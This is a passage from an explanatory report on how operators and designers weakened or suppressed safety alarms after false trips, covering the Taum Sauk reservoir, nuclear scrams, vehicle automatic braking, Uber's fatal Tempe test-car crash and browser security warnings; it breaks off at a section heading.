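The forum contributor also says that machinery moving pipe on and off the drill floor caused some of the false alarms by setting off a gas sensor near the engines' air intakes. On another Transocean rig, the Deepwater Millennium, the watch had two minutes to acknowledge an alarm before the general alarm sounded, so the crew rarely had a reason to inhibit anything. If the contributor is right, a short delay could have let the crew sleep through most false alarms and still woken them if the bridge did not respond.

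### The reservoir at Taum Sauk

False trips led staff to weaken an automatic shutdown at the Taum Sauk power station in Missouri. The station pumped water to a mountaintop reservoir at night and generated electricity by letting it run back down. As a backup to the main level sensors, two probes near the top of the reservoir wall were meant to stop the pumps if water touched the probes. A similar pair near the bottom stopped the turbines before the reservoir ran too low.

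FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), by staff of the federal agency that licenses US hydroelectric dams, says that either probe in a pair could originally trigger an emergency stop. Plant staff attributed several false trips to waves and reprogrammed the system to act only if a probe stayed wet for 60 seconds. They also changed the voting from one out of two to two out of two, so both probes had to be wet. In the worked example, the voting change makes a failure on demand 150 times more likely if the sensors fail independently, and about 17 times more likely if they share some failures.

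By 14 December 2005 the pipes holding the main sensors had come loose, and the sensors read about four feet too low. The pumps kept running until water poured over the wall and washed away the rock beneath it. The reservoir emptied within 25 minutes. Courthouse News reports that the flood destroyed a park superintendent's house and injured the family of five but killed no one.

The lower of the two upper probes was probably under water before the pumps stopped, and both probes worked in later tests. The system did not respond to the lower probe alone because it required both to be under water. FERC calculated that if either probe could have stopped the pumps after ten seconds, the water would have peaked at least 3.6 inches lower. Water would still have overflowed because both probes were higher than the lowest part of the wall.

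The evidence linking the changes to false trips is strong for the delay and for the lower pair of probes. FERC found no record of why the voting was changed for the upper pair, which was the voting that mattered that night. Someone suggested in an interview that staff had changed it to keep the two pairs consistent. If so, a remedy for false trips at the bottom of the reservoir weakened the protection at the top, where the remedy may not have been needed.

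Operators have also disabled protection for reasons other than false alarms. Employees at the Taum Sauk reservoir had raised the upper probes so far that they effectively disabled them, according to a state police report described in St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007). The owner, Ameren, liked to fill the reservoir as high as possible because every foot of water could generate profitable electricity. The plant's superintendent told police that he had felt pressure from his bosses after ordering a slightly lower level that October, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Report shows Ameren Corp. moved alarm gauges before dam collapse*. Poor maintenance also contributed. Staff found loose pipes that October and set the pumps to stop two feet lower to allow for the resulting error, but the pipes moved further before anyone secured them.

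Preventing the false trips would therefore have solved only part of the problem, but it would have been easy. FERC doubted that a wave would touch a probe for more than a few seconds, so a ten-second delay should have been enough. With one pump running, the water rises about an eighth of an inch in ten seconds, compared with three quarters of an inch in a minute. But the plant had no formal process for reviewing or testing such changes, and the investigators found no technical reason for choosing a 60-second delay.

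### Fewer reactor shutdowns

US nuclear plants have greatly reduced their unplanned shutdowns and, as far as the evidence shows, have not become less safe. A scram is a sudden reactor shutdown in which control rods drop or slide into the core. In 1980 the median US plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic scrams. By 2000 the median had been zero for three years in a row, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020).

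Most of these scrams were probably not spurious. *Reducing the frequency of scrams in US nuclear power plants*, a 1985 conference paper, found that the most frequent causes were problems with turbines, generators and the systems that supply water to make steam. A reactor should shut down if its water supply fails. Faults in the protection system were also a significant cause, but more accurate sensors could have prevented only some of the scrams.

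The industry therefore worked mainly on the conditions that set off the shutdowns. According to *Reducing boiling water reactor scram frequency*, an industry council committed every US nuclear utility in 1985 to policies for reducing unplanned scrams. Teams visited the plants with the fewest scrams and compiled a list of more than 100 changes to design, maintenance and training.

Engineers also looked for trip settings that were stricter than necessary. *Reducing scrams by modifying reactor setpoints for a Westinghouse four-loop plant* describes calculations of heat and water flow meant to show which settings a plant could relax or remove without exceeding its safety limits. Relaxing or removing a setting makes a protection system less likely to act, as the changes at Taum Sauk did, but here the engineers first calculated how much margin the plant would lose.

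The Nuclear Energy Institute reports that unplanned shutdowns have fallen by a factor of six since the late 1980s, and that risk, as modeled by the regulator, the NRC, has fallen by a factor of three to seven at a range of representative plants. But the institute represents the industry, and better equipment would reduce both shutdowns and risk, so these figures are not proof that relaxed settings were harmless. The NRC's count of safety-system activations also fell sharply after 1985, to about 25 across roughly 104 reactors in the 2007 fiscal year, which could reflect either fewer problems or less sensitive settings. A better sign is that the industry had no significant operational events in 2018, since relaxed settings would not have hidden a serious accident.

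Reducing shutdowns also saves a lot of money. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams* lists 771 scrams since 2011, 311 of them started by operators by hand. It lists only 11 scrams for the first part of 2026. Over the last five years, reactors have taken an average of about 11 days to return to full power. An operator who could avoid losing that operating time by bypassing a trip would have a strong incentive to do so, but these statistics don't count bypasses, so they can't show whether bypassing became rarer as shutdowns did.

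## Automatic braking and lane warnings in cars and trucks

A driver can often switch off a car's safety system with one button, without the permits, time limits or logs that industrial standards require. In a 2016 US survey, lane systems were on in about half of the vehicles that had them, compared with 93 per cent for front crash prevention. By 2023 most drivers kept both on. Between 2016 and 2023, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened two inquiries into cars and trucks that braked for no apparent reason.

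### When the brakes come on

Automatic emergency braking uses radar, cameras or both to track what is ahead. When the distance and closing speed suggest an imminent collision, the system warns the driver, applies the brakes if the driver does not, and adds force if the driver brakes too gently (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024 rule).

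The faster the vehicle is going, the earlier the system has to act. A vehicle that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v and can slow down at a rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. Dividing that distance by v gives the latest moment to brake, measured as the time left before the collision:

latest time to brake = v / 2a

If hard braking slows a car by 8 metres per second squared, it must begin at least 0.7 seconds before impact at 25 mph, and 1.4 seconds before impact at 50 mph, to prevent a collision. Swerving takes about as long at any speed. Moving two metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds. At 25 mph the system can therefore wait until the driver can no longer steer clear, so it will seldom brake needlessly. At 50 mph it has to brake half a second before that point, when the driver may still be about to change lanes safely. Emergency braking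 at highway speeds therefore cannot always wait for the driver to act, whereas the US Air Force's ground collision system could usually wait until after a pilot would have pulled up.

The sensors can also detect a danger that isn't there. For example, an overhead sign can return a strong radar echo, which the system has to distinguish from the echo of a stopped vehicle.

Unlike emergency braking, adaptive cruise control brakes routinely, because it holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows down to keep a gap from the vehicle ahead. It does this only while the driver has it on, whereas emergency braking monitors the road whether or not cruise control is on. People call unexpected braking by either system "phantom braking", but a driver who switches off emergency braking loses a protection against crashes, while one who switches off cruise control loses mainly a convenience.

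### Tesla's cruise control

The Tesla inquiry concerned cruise control. NHTSA opened it on 16 February 2022, after 314 owners complained, and it covered 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. *ODI Resume* (2026), the closing summary from NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, says the alleged defect occurred only when drivers were using cruise control or the Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features. It describes the problem as "separate and distinct" from emergency braking, which gives audible and visual collision warnings when it intervenes.

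A car at highway speed typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers said this happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road. Losing 15 mph in two seconds means braking at about a third of g, enough to alarm the driver and anyone following closely. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

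The regulator eventually received 1,182 complaints, while Tesla had 25,731 reports. Without duplicates, the total was about 25,900, or one report for every 27 cars. Some of the evidence was consistent with a link to Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026.

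The software updates probably explain some of this fall, but complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake needlessly. Complaints had risen around the time of a recall, press coverage and the opening of the inquiry, so they would probably have fallen anyway as publicity faded. Drivers who stopped using cruise control would also have had nothing more to report.

NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to act, citing the low demonstrated hazard to drivers. It added that closing the inquiry did not rule out a safety defect.

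### Daimler's emergency braking

On 26 May 2023, NHTSA opened an inquiry into automatic emergency braking in trucks after 18 complaints, some of which described sudden braking near bridges and overhead signs, Trucking Dive reported. The inquiry covers about 250,000 Freightliner Cascadia and Western Star 5700 trucks that Daimler Trucks North America made for the 2017 to 2022 model years.

On 23 October 2025 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) counts 347 reports that may relate to the defect, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler replied that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by about 5 mph. Even if that is true, a few longer activations could have caused all 24 crashes, though NHTSA has not established that false braking caused any of them.

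There was one report for every 720 trucks, compared with one for every 27 Teslas, but only the truck reports included crashes. This may be because the trucks' emergency brakes act more forcefully than the Teslas' cruise control, or because truck operators report only the more serious events. The reports don't give the number of false activations per mile, so they cannot show which vehicles more often brake needlessly.

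NHTSA also found that three versions of one braking system, Detroit Assurance, had similar failure rates, while trucks of the same models and years with another system, Wabco's OnGuard, had significantly fewer claims. The fault therefore seems more likely to be in Detroit Assurance than in the roads or the trucks. OnGuard may have fewer claims because it has better sensors, or only because it has a higher threshold for braking and so misses more real obstacles.

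In a letter of 27 April 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked Daimler for information that could distinguish between these explanations. It requested the required false-positive rate and the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It also asked how a driver can override the braking, including whether the driver must fully release the accelerator before pressing it again. NHTSA (2026) later extended the deadline for some answers to 13 July. The inquiry still appeared to be open in early December 2026, and Daimler had apparently not recalled any trucks over the fault.

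### Which lane systems drivers leave on

A lane departure warning sounds or vibrates when the vehicle starts to leave its lane and the driver has not signalled. Lane departure prevention also steers the vehicle back or brakes lightly on one side. Many unwanted warnings are nuisance alarms because drivers often change lanes without signalling, and the system correctly detects a departure they intended.

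The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, sends observers to dealers' service departments to see which systems drivers leave on. It first studied only Hondas, then surveyed several makes in 2016 and 2023. Both surveys covered lane systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the vehicle. *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2018) reports that lane systems were on in 51 per cent of 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers in 2016. Owners who had switched them off were more likely to find the warnings distracting and unnecessary.

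*Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports that in 2023 the figure was 87 per cent of 2,384 vehicles around Washington, DC, from six manufacturers. The vibration and sound figures come from IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017).

| Design | Share switched on | Alternative | Share switched on |
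|---|---|---|---|
| Lane warning by vibration, 2016 | 54% | Lane warning by sound, 2016 | 46% |
| Lane system that can steer, 2023 | 87% | Lane warning only, 2023 | 59% |
| Lane system controlled through a menu, 2023 | 93% | Lane system with an on/off button, 2023 | 81% |
| Visual speed warning, 2023 | 70% | Audible speed warning, 2023 | 14% |

There is good evidence that drivers prefer vibration to sound. In 2023, Hyundai and Kia still warned mainly by sound, and the lane system was on in 63 per cent of Hyundais and 56 per cent of Kias. Ford, Honda and Volvo used vibration, and Mazda let drivers choose between the two. Between 75 and 99 per cent of vehicles from these four makes had the system on. Cox and colleagues also cite a large field test in which drivers who had a choice preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one.

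The 2023 comparison between steering and warning alone is much weaker, because only 22 vehicles had a warning and no steering. The warning was on in all 12 Mazdas but in only one of the ten Hyundais. The 2016 study had more vehicles of each kind, and those that could steer were 35 per cent more likely to have their systems on. Some drivers still prefer a warning alone. Among Fords that could do both, 42 per cent had only the warning on and 35 per cent had the steering on.

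A system is harder to switch off through a menu than with a button. After allowing for make, age, mileage and other differences, Cox and colleagues found that systems controlled through a menu were 15 per cent more likely to be on than those controlled by a button. But Mazda sold both designs, and almost no owners switched off either. The extra steps probably matter only to drivers who want the system off.

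The gap between audible and visual speed warnings partly reflects manufacturers' default settings. According to its manual, one Mazda model left the factory with the speed limit displayed and the warnings off. In the study, 77 per cent of Mazdas had that combination, and only 2 per cent had the sound on. Sixteen of the 19 Hyundais and Kias had the sound on. Three-quarters of the vehicles that could sound a speed warning were Volvos, and 15 per cent of those had it turned on, so Volvos largely determine the overall figure for audible warnings.

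Speeding warnings are usually correct, but they annoy drivers who are speeding on purpose. In an IIHS survey, 80 per cent of drivers said they would accept an audible alert at 10 mph over the limit, compared with 30 per cent at 1 or 2 mph over. A higher threshold would miss minor speeding but might persuade more drivers to leave the sound on.

### Why more drivers keep lane systems on

Part of the rise in use from 51 to 87 per cent comes from which vehicles were sampled. Mazdas and Volvos, which had the highest rates, made up 60 per cent of the 2023 sample because observers spent longer at those dealers. Giving each of the six makes equal weight would lower the 2023 figure to about 77 per cent. Use also rose among Ford, Honda and Volvo vehicles with steering assistance, so sampling does not explain the whole increase.

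The spread of systems that can steer the vehicle explains another part of the increase. The share of vehicles with such a system rose from 44 per cent in 2016 to 99 per cent in 2023. If these vehicles were 35 per cent more likely to have the system on, about 60 per cent of them and 44 per cent of the others had it on in 2016. Adding steering to nearly every vehicle would then have raised the overall rate from 51 to about 60 per cent. About half of the 2023 vehicles also used a menu, compared with only one model in 2016. If vehicles with a menu were 15 per cent more likely to have the system on, this would add another four or five percentage points.

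These effects overlap, since good design may be the reason Mazda and Volvo owners keep their systems on. Vibration and better steering probably account for part of the remaining increase. Cox and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers more often left lane systems on when the systems steered sooner and prevented more drifts. They also cite a simulator experiment in which drivers found a system with fewer false warnings more pleasant to use.

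In IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024), Cox attributes the results to better designs combined with "a growing acceptance of crash avoidance systems". The surveys did not measure this acceptance directly, and one comparison suggests that it had little effect. In 2016, 46 per cent of systems that warned by sound were on. In 2023, the figure for Hyundai and Kia together was 62 per cent, and nearly all of those vehicles could also steer. A 35 per cent increase for steering would account for the whole rise from 46 to 62. This calculation is crude because the makes differed, but the rate should have risen further if drivers had become much more tolerant of beeping.

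There is also little sign that drivers tire of the systems with experience. In 2023 a lane system was 2 per cent less likely to be on for each additional 10,000 miles on the odometer, which would fit growing annoyance, but 2 per cent more likely to be on for each additional year of the car's age. The two effects cancel out for a car driven 10,000 miles a year.

Two limits of the survey affect all these explanations. Drivers around Washington are more urban, better educated and richer than the national average. The observers also saw each vehicle on only one day, so an owner who uses a button to silence the system on a winding road and turns it back on afterwards would count as a user.

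### What drivers lose by switching off

According to the studies that Cox and colleagues cite, forward collision warning with automatic braking reduces front-to-rear crashes by up to half, while lane departure warnings reduce the crashes they target by only 3 to 11 per cent. Drivers switching off their lane warnings may account for some of this difference. If only half of the drivers in the lane studies had their warnings on, and those drivers were otherwise typical, the reduction among them would be about twice the reported figure.

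Few drivers switch off automatic braking. In both surveys it was on in 93 per cent of the vehicles where it could be switched off permanently, though the 2016 figure includes systems that only warned. The 2023 survey included only 293 such vehicles, because most of the manufacturers had removed the option or made the braking come back on at each start. Ford F-150 pickups had the highest rate of switching off, at 14 per cent. Ford lets owners of these trucks switch the braking off because equipment on the front bumper, such as a snowplough, can interfere with it.

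NHTSA estimates that its new braking standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. It has no comparable estimate of the harm from false braking. On present evidence, a car driver who disables emergency braking after a needless activation probably adds much more risk than they remove. That may not be true for a truck whose system repeatedly brakes hard under bridges.

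### Rules on false braking and switching off

No federal standard for automatic braking is yet in force for new US cars, but nearly all of them have the feature under a voluntary pledge. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that the 20 participating companies have now extended automatic braking to vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. The pledge requires only that a system slow the vehicle by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. At such low speeds, a maker can set the brakes to act very late, which avoids most needless activations.

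The 2024 standard is much more demanding. It will require vehicles to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in the dark and brake for imminent collisions at up to 90 mph. It also includes two tests for false activation, which are described in the Department of Transportation's 2023 proposal. In the steel trench plate test, the car drives over a metal plate like those that cover holes in the road, and in the pass-through test, it drives between two parked vehicles.

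Neither test includes bridges, overhead signs or road shadows, which drivers described in the Daimler and Tesla complaints, so a system could pass both tests and still brake needlessly in ordinary traffic. The standard also does not cover heavy trucks such as Daimler's. A separate rule for those trucks is only a proposal, and the agencies planned a revised version for July 2026, according to Safety+Health's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* (2026).

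Commenters on the US proposal disagreed about whether drivers should be able to switch off automatic braking. Several cities and safety groups supported a ban on switching it off, arguing that doing so would reduce the benefits. Carmakers and suppliers wanted an off switch, partly to limit customers' dissatisfaction. The dealers' association said that false activations were a significant source of complaints, and that only 59 per cent of owners in a Consumer Reports survey were satisfied with their braking systems. SEMA News, published by the vehicle accessory makers' trade body, reports that the final rule bans deactivation except in very limited law enforcement circumstances.

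A ban stops drivers from bypassing the system, but the maker still has to deal with their complaints about false alarms. The maker can improve the sensors or raise the threshold for triggering the system, though the standard's performance tests limit how high the threshold can be. Developers of self-driving test cars had more freedom, and Uber suppressed emergency braking in its test cars.

European rules let drivers switch automatic braking off for one trip. Under UN Regulation 152, which applies to cars and vans, switching it off must take at least two deliberate actions, and the system must come back on at the next start. The regulation also requires makers to design the system to avoid braking when no collision is imminent. New cars in the European Union must also have speed warnings, which drivers can switch off but which come back on at each start. Because these systems reset, a driver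 who switches one off in annoyance does not lose its protection on later trips.

The US standard may still change. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the carmakers' association challenged the standard in court in January 2025, after the association's president had said that it would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". The case has been on hold since February 2025. On 24 November 2026 the regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA's tests of 2025 models had shown that the systems could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light.

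Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called this "an unnecessary delay" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). NHTSA has asked for public comments and for data on how often the systems brake falsely and how dangerous that is.

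## Uber's test car in Tempe and suppressed emergency braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake hard, because Uber's engineers had programmed it to hold back in case the alarm was false. Uber had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever the software was driving.

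The operator in the driver's seat made neither decision. The designers had limited the protection long before the trip, as with the altitude limit on collision advisories in the Washington accident. No federal rule prohibited this, because the United States had no safety standard for self-driving systems and did not require emergency braking in cars.

### From detection to impact

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final accident report, reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car's radar first detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, then tracked her until the collision.

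| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and stationary by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
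| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal assigned according to its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally assigned the goal of continuing along that lane, while the software gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. Each time an object's class changed, the software discarded its past positions, so it never kept enough of Herzberg's to show that she was walking steadily across the road. It also never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not given pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing.

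At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was too far into the lane for that, and the software registered an emergency. The car had slowed slightly, but only for a right turn at the next junction, and it hit her at 39 mph.

Faulty tracking therefore used up 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds, before any rule about false alarms came into play.

### One second of "action suppression"

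Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The car gave the operator no sound or light signal when that second began, although IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the system alerted the driver at that point.

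If the car could then still avoid the collision within the two limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the collision. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

This rule was stricter than a one-second delay suggests. By definition, an emergency was a situation in which the car already could not avoid a collision within its braking limits. If the car and the obstacle stayed on course, the collision would be even harder to avoid a second later. The car could then brake hard only if the situation had eased during that second, so it never braked hard for a real danger that stayed unchanged.

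Within Uber's braking limits, the car could not have stopped in time once the software recognised the emergency. At 43 mph, the formula for the latest moment to brake, v/2a, gives 1.4 seconds before impact for Uber's maximum of 7 metres per second squared. Because braking could build up only gradually, the car needed about 2 seconds. Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would put the latest moment at 1.1 seconds. Without Uber's limits, the car could only just have stopped in time, assuming that its brakes took full effect instantly.

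### The false alarms Uber wanted to avoid

Uber told investigators that it introduced action suppression because the software might detect hazards that did not exist and cause extreme manoeuvres. Business Insider interviewed current and former employees and read internal emails. Several employees said the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for obstacles. Uber denied that the cars stopped for shadows and said they stopped for real branches in the road.

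In a November 2017 email, engineers argued that sudden braking or swerving could cause an accident if other drivers were not paying attention, and that the operator would take over in a real emergency. The concern about sudden maneuvers was plausible. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber's cars had in self-driving mode before Tempe, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. But the NTSB does not report how many of those collisions followed needless braking.

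Comfort may have been another motive. Business Insider reported that two days before that email, Uber's product team had asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration. Employees said managers wanted to impress the new chief executive with a smooth ride. These are insiders' allegations, not NTSB findings, and the engineers gave safety as the reason in their email.

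### Why Volvo's braking was off

News reports often gave the wrong reason for disabling Volvo's system. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report* of May 2018 said that Uber did not enable emergency braking while the car was under computer control, to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". This referred to braking by Uber's own software, but Fortune (2018) gave it as the reason for disabling Volvo's system.

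Uber and Volvo gave two different reasons for switching off the Volvo system. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, so either system might misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize if both systems sent braking commands. Neither reason concerns false alarms in the usual sense, though radar interference might have caused some.

Both problems were real, but Uber solved them within nine months of the crash. It moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system had priority in which circumstances. Uber could presumably have done this earlier if it had considered the Volvo system essential.

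Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and direction. A warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on at 1.4 seconds. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo had an interest in a good result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The speeds below 10 mph also look optimistic. According to the NTSB, the system can slow the car by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian, which would leave about 15 mph from a starting speed of 43 mph. But a physical test supports the general finding. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, drove the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

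### The operator as the last defence

Uber required operators to watch the road, keep their hands just above the steering wheel and their foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. Operators also recorded unusual events on a tablet. The operator in Tempe had driven the same loop 73 times in self-driving mode. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

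An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which the NTSB concluded would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But the NTSB treated the operator's inattention as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system that seldom fails, much as they stop checking for hazards themselves when an alarm seldom misses one.

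Uber had reason to know its operators were not a dependable safeguard. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Supervisors rarely checked video from the in-car cameras, so they probably missed other cases. Days before the crash, manager Robbie Miller emailed the project's leaders about poor behaviour by operators, some of whom appeared to lack proper training, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). He asked for a second person in each car.

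Until the autumn of 2017, Uber used two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to a single operator, which let it run more cars. If Business Insider's dates are right, the engineers decided only weeks later to leave emergencies to the operator. Uber therefore came to rely more on the operator soon after removing the colleague who might have noticed the phone.

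### How the investigators divided the causes

The NTSB concluded that the crash was probably caused by the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. ISHN reports that Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by Uber.

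This list does not include action suppression. Visual Expert criticises the NTSB for leaving out the driving system's own faults, including the one-second delay. But separate findings in the NTSB report say that Uber increased the risk of testing on public roads by ruling out hard braking when a crash was unavoidable, and by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it. The NTSB was more lenient about the delay, which it said "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in an experimental system that is bound to give false alarms.

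### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. Its internal audit recommended an independent system that would brake automatically when a collision was imminent, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. When testing resumed on 20 December 2018, Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on while Uber's software drove. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds.

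Uber also changed the software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassified the object, and to allow for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Engineers shortened the suppression period in steps and then removed it. The car could now brake hard to lessen a collision it could not avoid, and its braking could build up four times as fast. Uber reran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of the software, which identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it.

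Uber told investigators that removing suppression had not increased hard braking for false emergencies, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. This is weak evidence that suppression had been unnecessary, because the cars were now driving a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, and at low speed the software can wait longer before it has to brake. Better tracking had probably removed some false alarms by itself. Nobody has published a comparable result at 45 mph, or a count of how often suppression prevented hard braking for false emergencies before the crash.

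### Suppression or the missing fallback?

The car's data allow a rough estimate of what each change would have achieved in Tempe. The estimates in the second and third rows do not account for the short delay before the brakes take effect.

| If Uber had changed only this | Likely result |
|---|---|
| No one-second wait, but the same rule against braking to soften a crash | An earlier alert and gentle slowing, with little effect on the speed |
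| Immediate braking to soften the crash, within the old limits | Impact at 30 to 35 mph |
| Immediate braking to soften the crash, with the faster build-up Uber later allowed | Impact at about 22 mph |
| Volvo's system left on | No collision in 17 of Volvo's 20 simulations |
| An attentive operator | Probably no collision, or a slower one |

An independent estimate is close to the one in the third row. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*, Humphreys calculates that braking for the last 1.3 seconds could have cut the speed from 43 to 24 mph, which would have given Herzberg a better chance of surviving.

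The one-second wait did little harm by itself in this crash, because the other braking rules would have prevented a strong response anyway. Without any of these rules, the car would have hit Herzberg at perhaps half the speed, and a working fallback would probably have given her a chance to avoid being hit at all. This supports the NTSB's view that the danger of suppressing a response depends on what other protection remains. With Volvo's braking on, Uber could have limited braking by its own software and still protected people in the road.

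Even a more attentive operator would not have made the rule safe in general. An operator can make up for suppressed braking only if the danger is visible for a few seconds, as it was in Tempe. If a child runs out from behind a parked car, an attentive operator sees the child no earlier than the sensors detect the child, and then needs time to react. The operator in Tempe took about a second from looking up to turning the wheel. With sudden dangers, the one-second period would often have ended before a human could do anything useful, so only another automatic system could have served as the fallback.

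Uber could also have suppressed braking only when a false alarm was most dangerous, but its rule applied whether or not a vehicle was following closely. The main risk of needless braking is being hit from behind, and the sensors cover the road behind as well as ahead. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* suggests requiring strong evidence for hard braking when somebody is following closely, and braking even for doubtful obstacles when nobody is.

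## Security warnings and permission prompts in software

Browser makers can count the security warnings their software shows and record how users respond. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed 25,405,944 such warnings shown to volunteers during ordinary browsing in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox, mostly in May and June 2013.

Browser warnings about malware, phishing and certificates fill the page and urge the user to leave, but let the user click through to the site. Malware and phishing warnings rely on Google's list of sites that install harmful software or trick people into giving up passwords. A certificate warning appears when the browser cannot verify the certificate used to prove a site's identity. An attacker may be intercepting the connection, or somebody may have forgotten to renew the certificate.

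| Users who clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware warning | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing warning | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate warning | 33.0% | 70.2% |

These rates were lower than many security researchers expected. In earlier laboratory studies, 55 to 80 per cent of participants clicked through a similar Firefox certificate warning, but in one of those studies more than 40 per cent said the laboratory setting had influenced them to do so.

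In both browsers, people overrode certificate warnings at least three times as often as the other kinds. Most certificate warnings are false alarms, whereas warnings based on Google's list are almost always right, so this is roughly the pattern to expect if people respond to positive predictive value. But the warnings also differ in appearance and in the harm they describe, and few users can know how often each kind is true.

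A click alone does not show whether the user ignored the warning or correctly judged it to be false, but many decisions were quick. Of the Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning, 47 per cent did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47 per cent of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. Chrome users were also quickest to dismiss the most common error, a certificate from an issuer the browser did not recognise. They overrode it 82 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt see signs of fatigue in this. But they also point out that an expired certificate often appears on a site that used to work, so the warning may surprise the user, whereas a site with an unrecognised issuer shows the warning on every visit.

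### Why most certificate warnings are false

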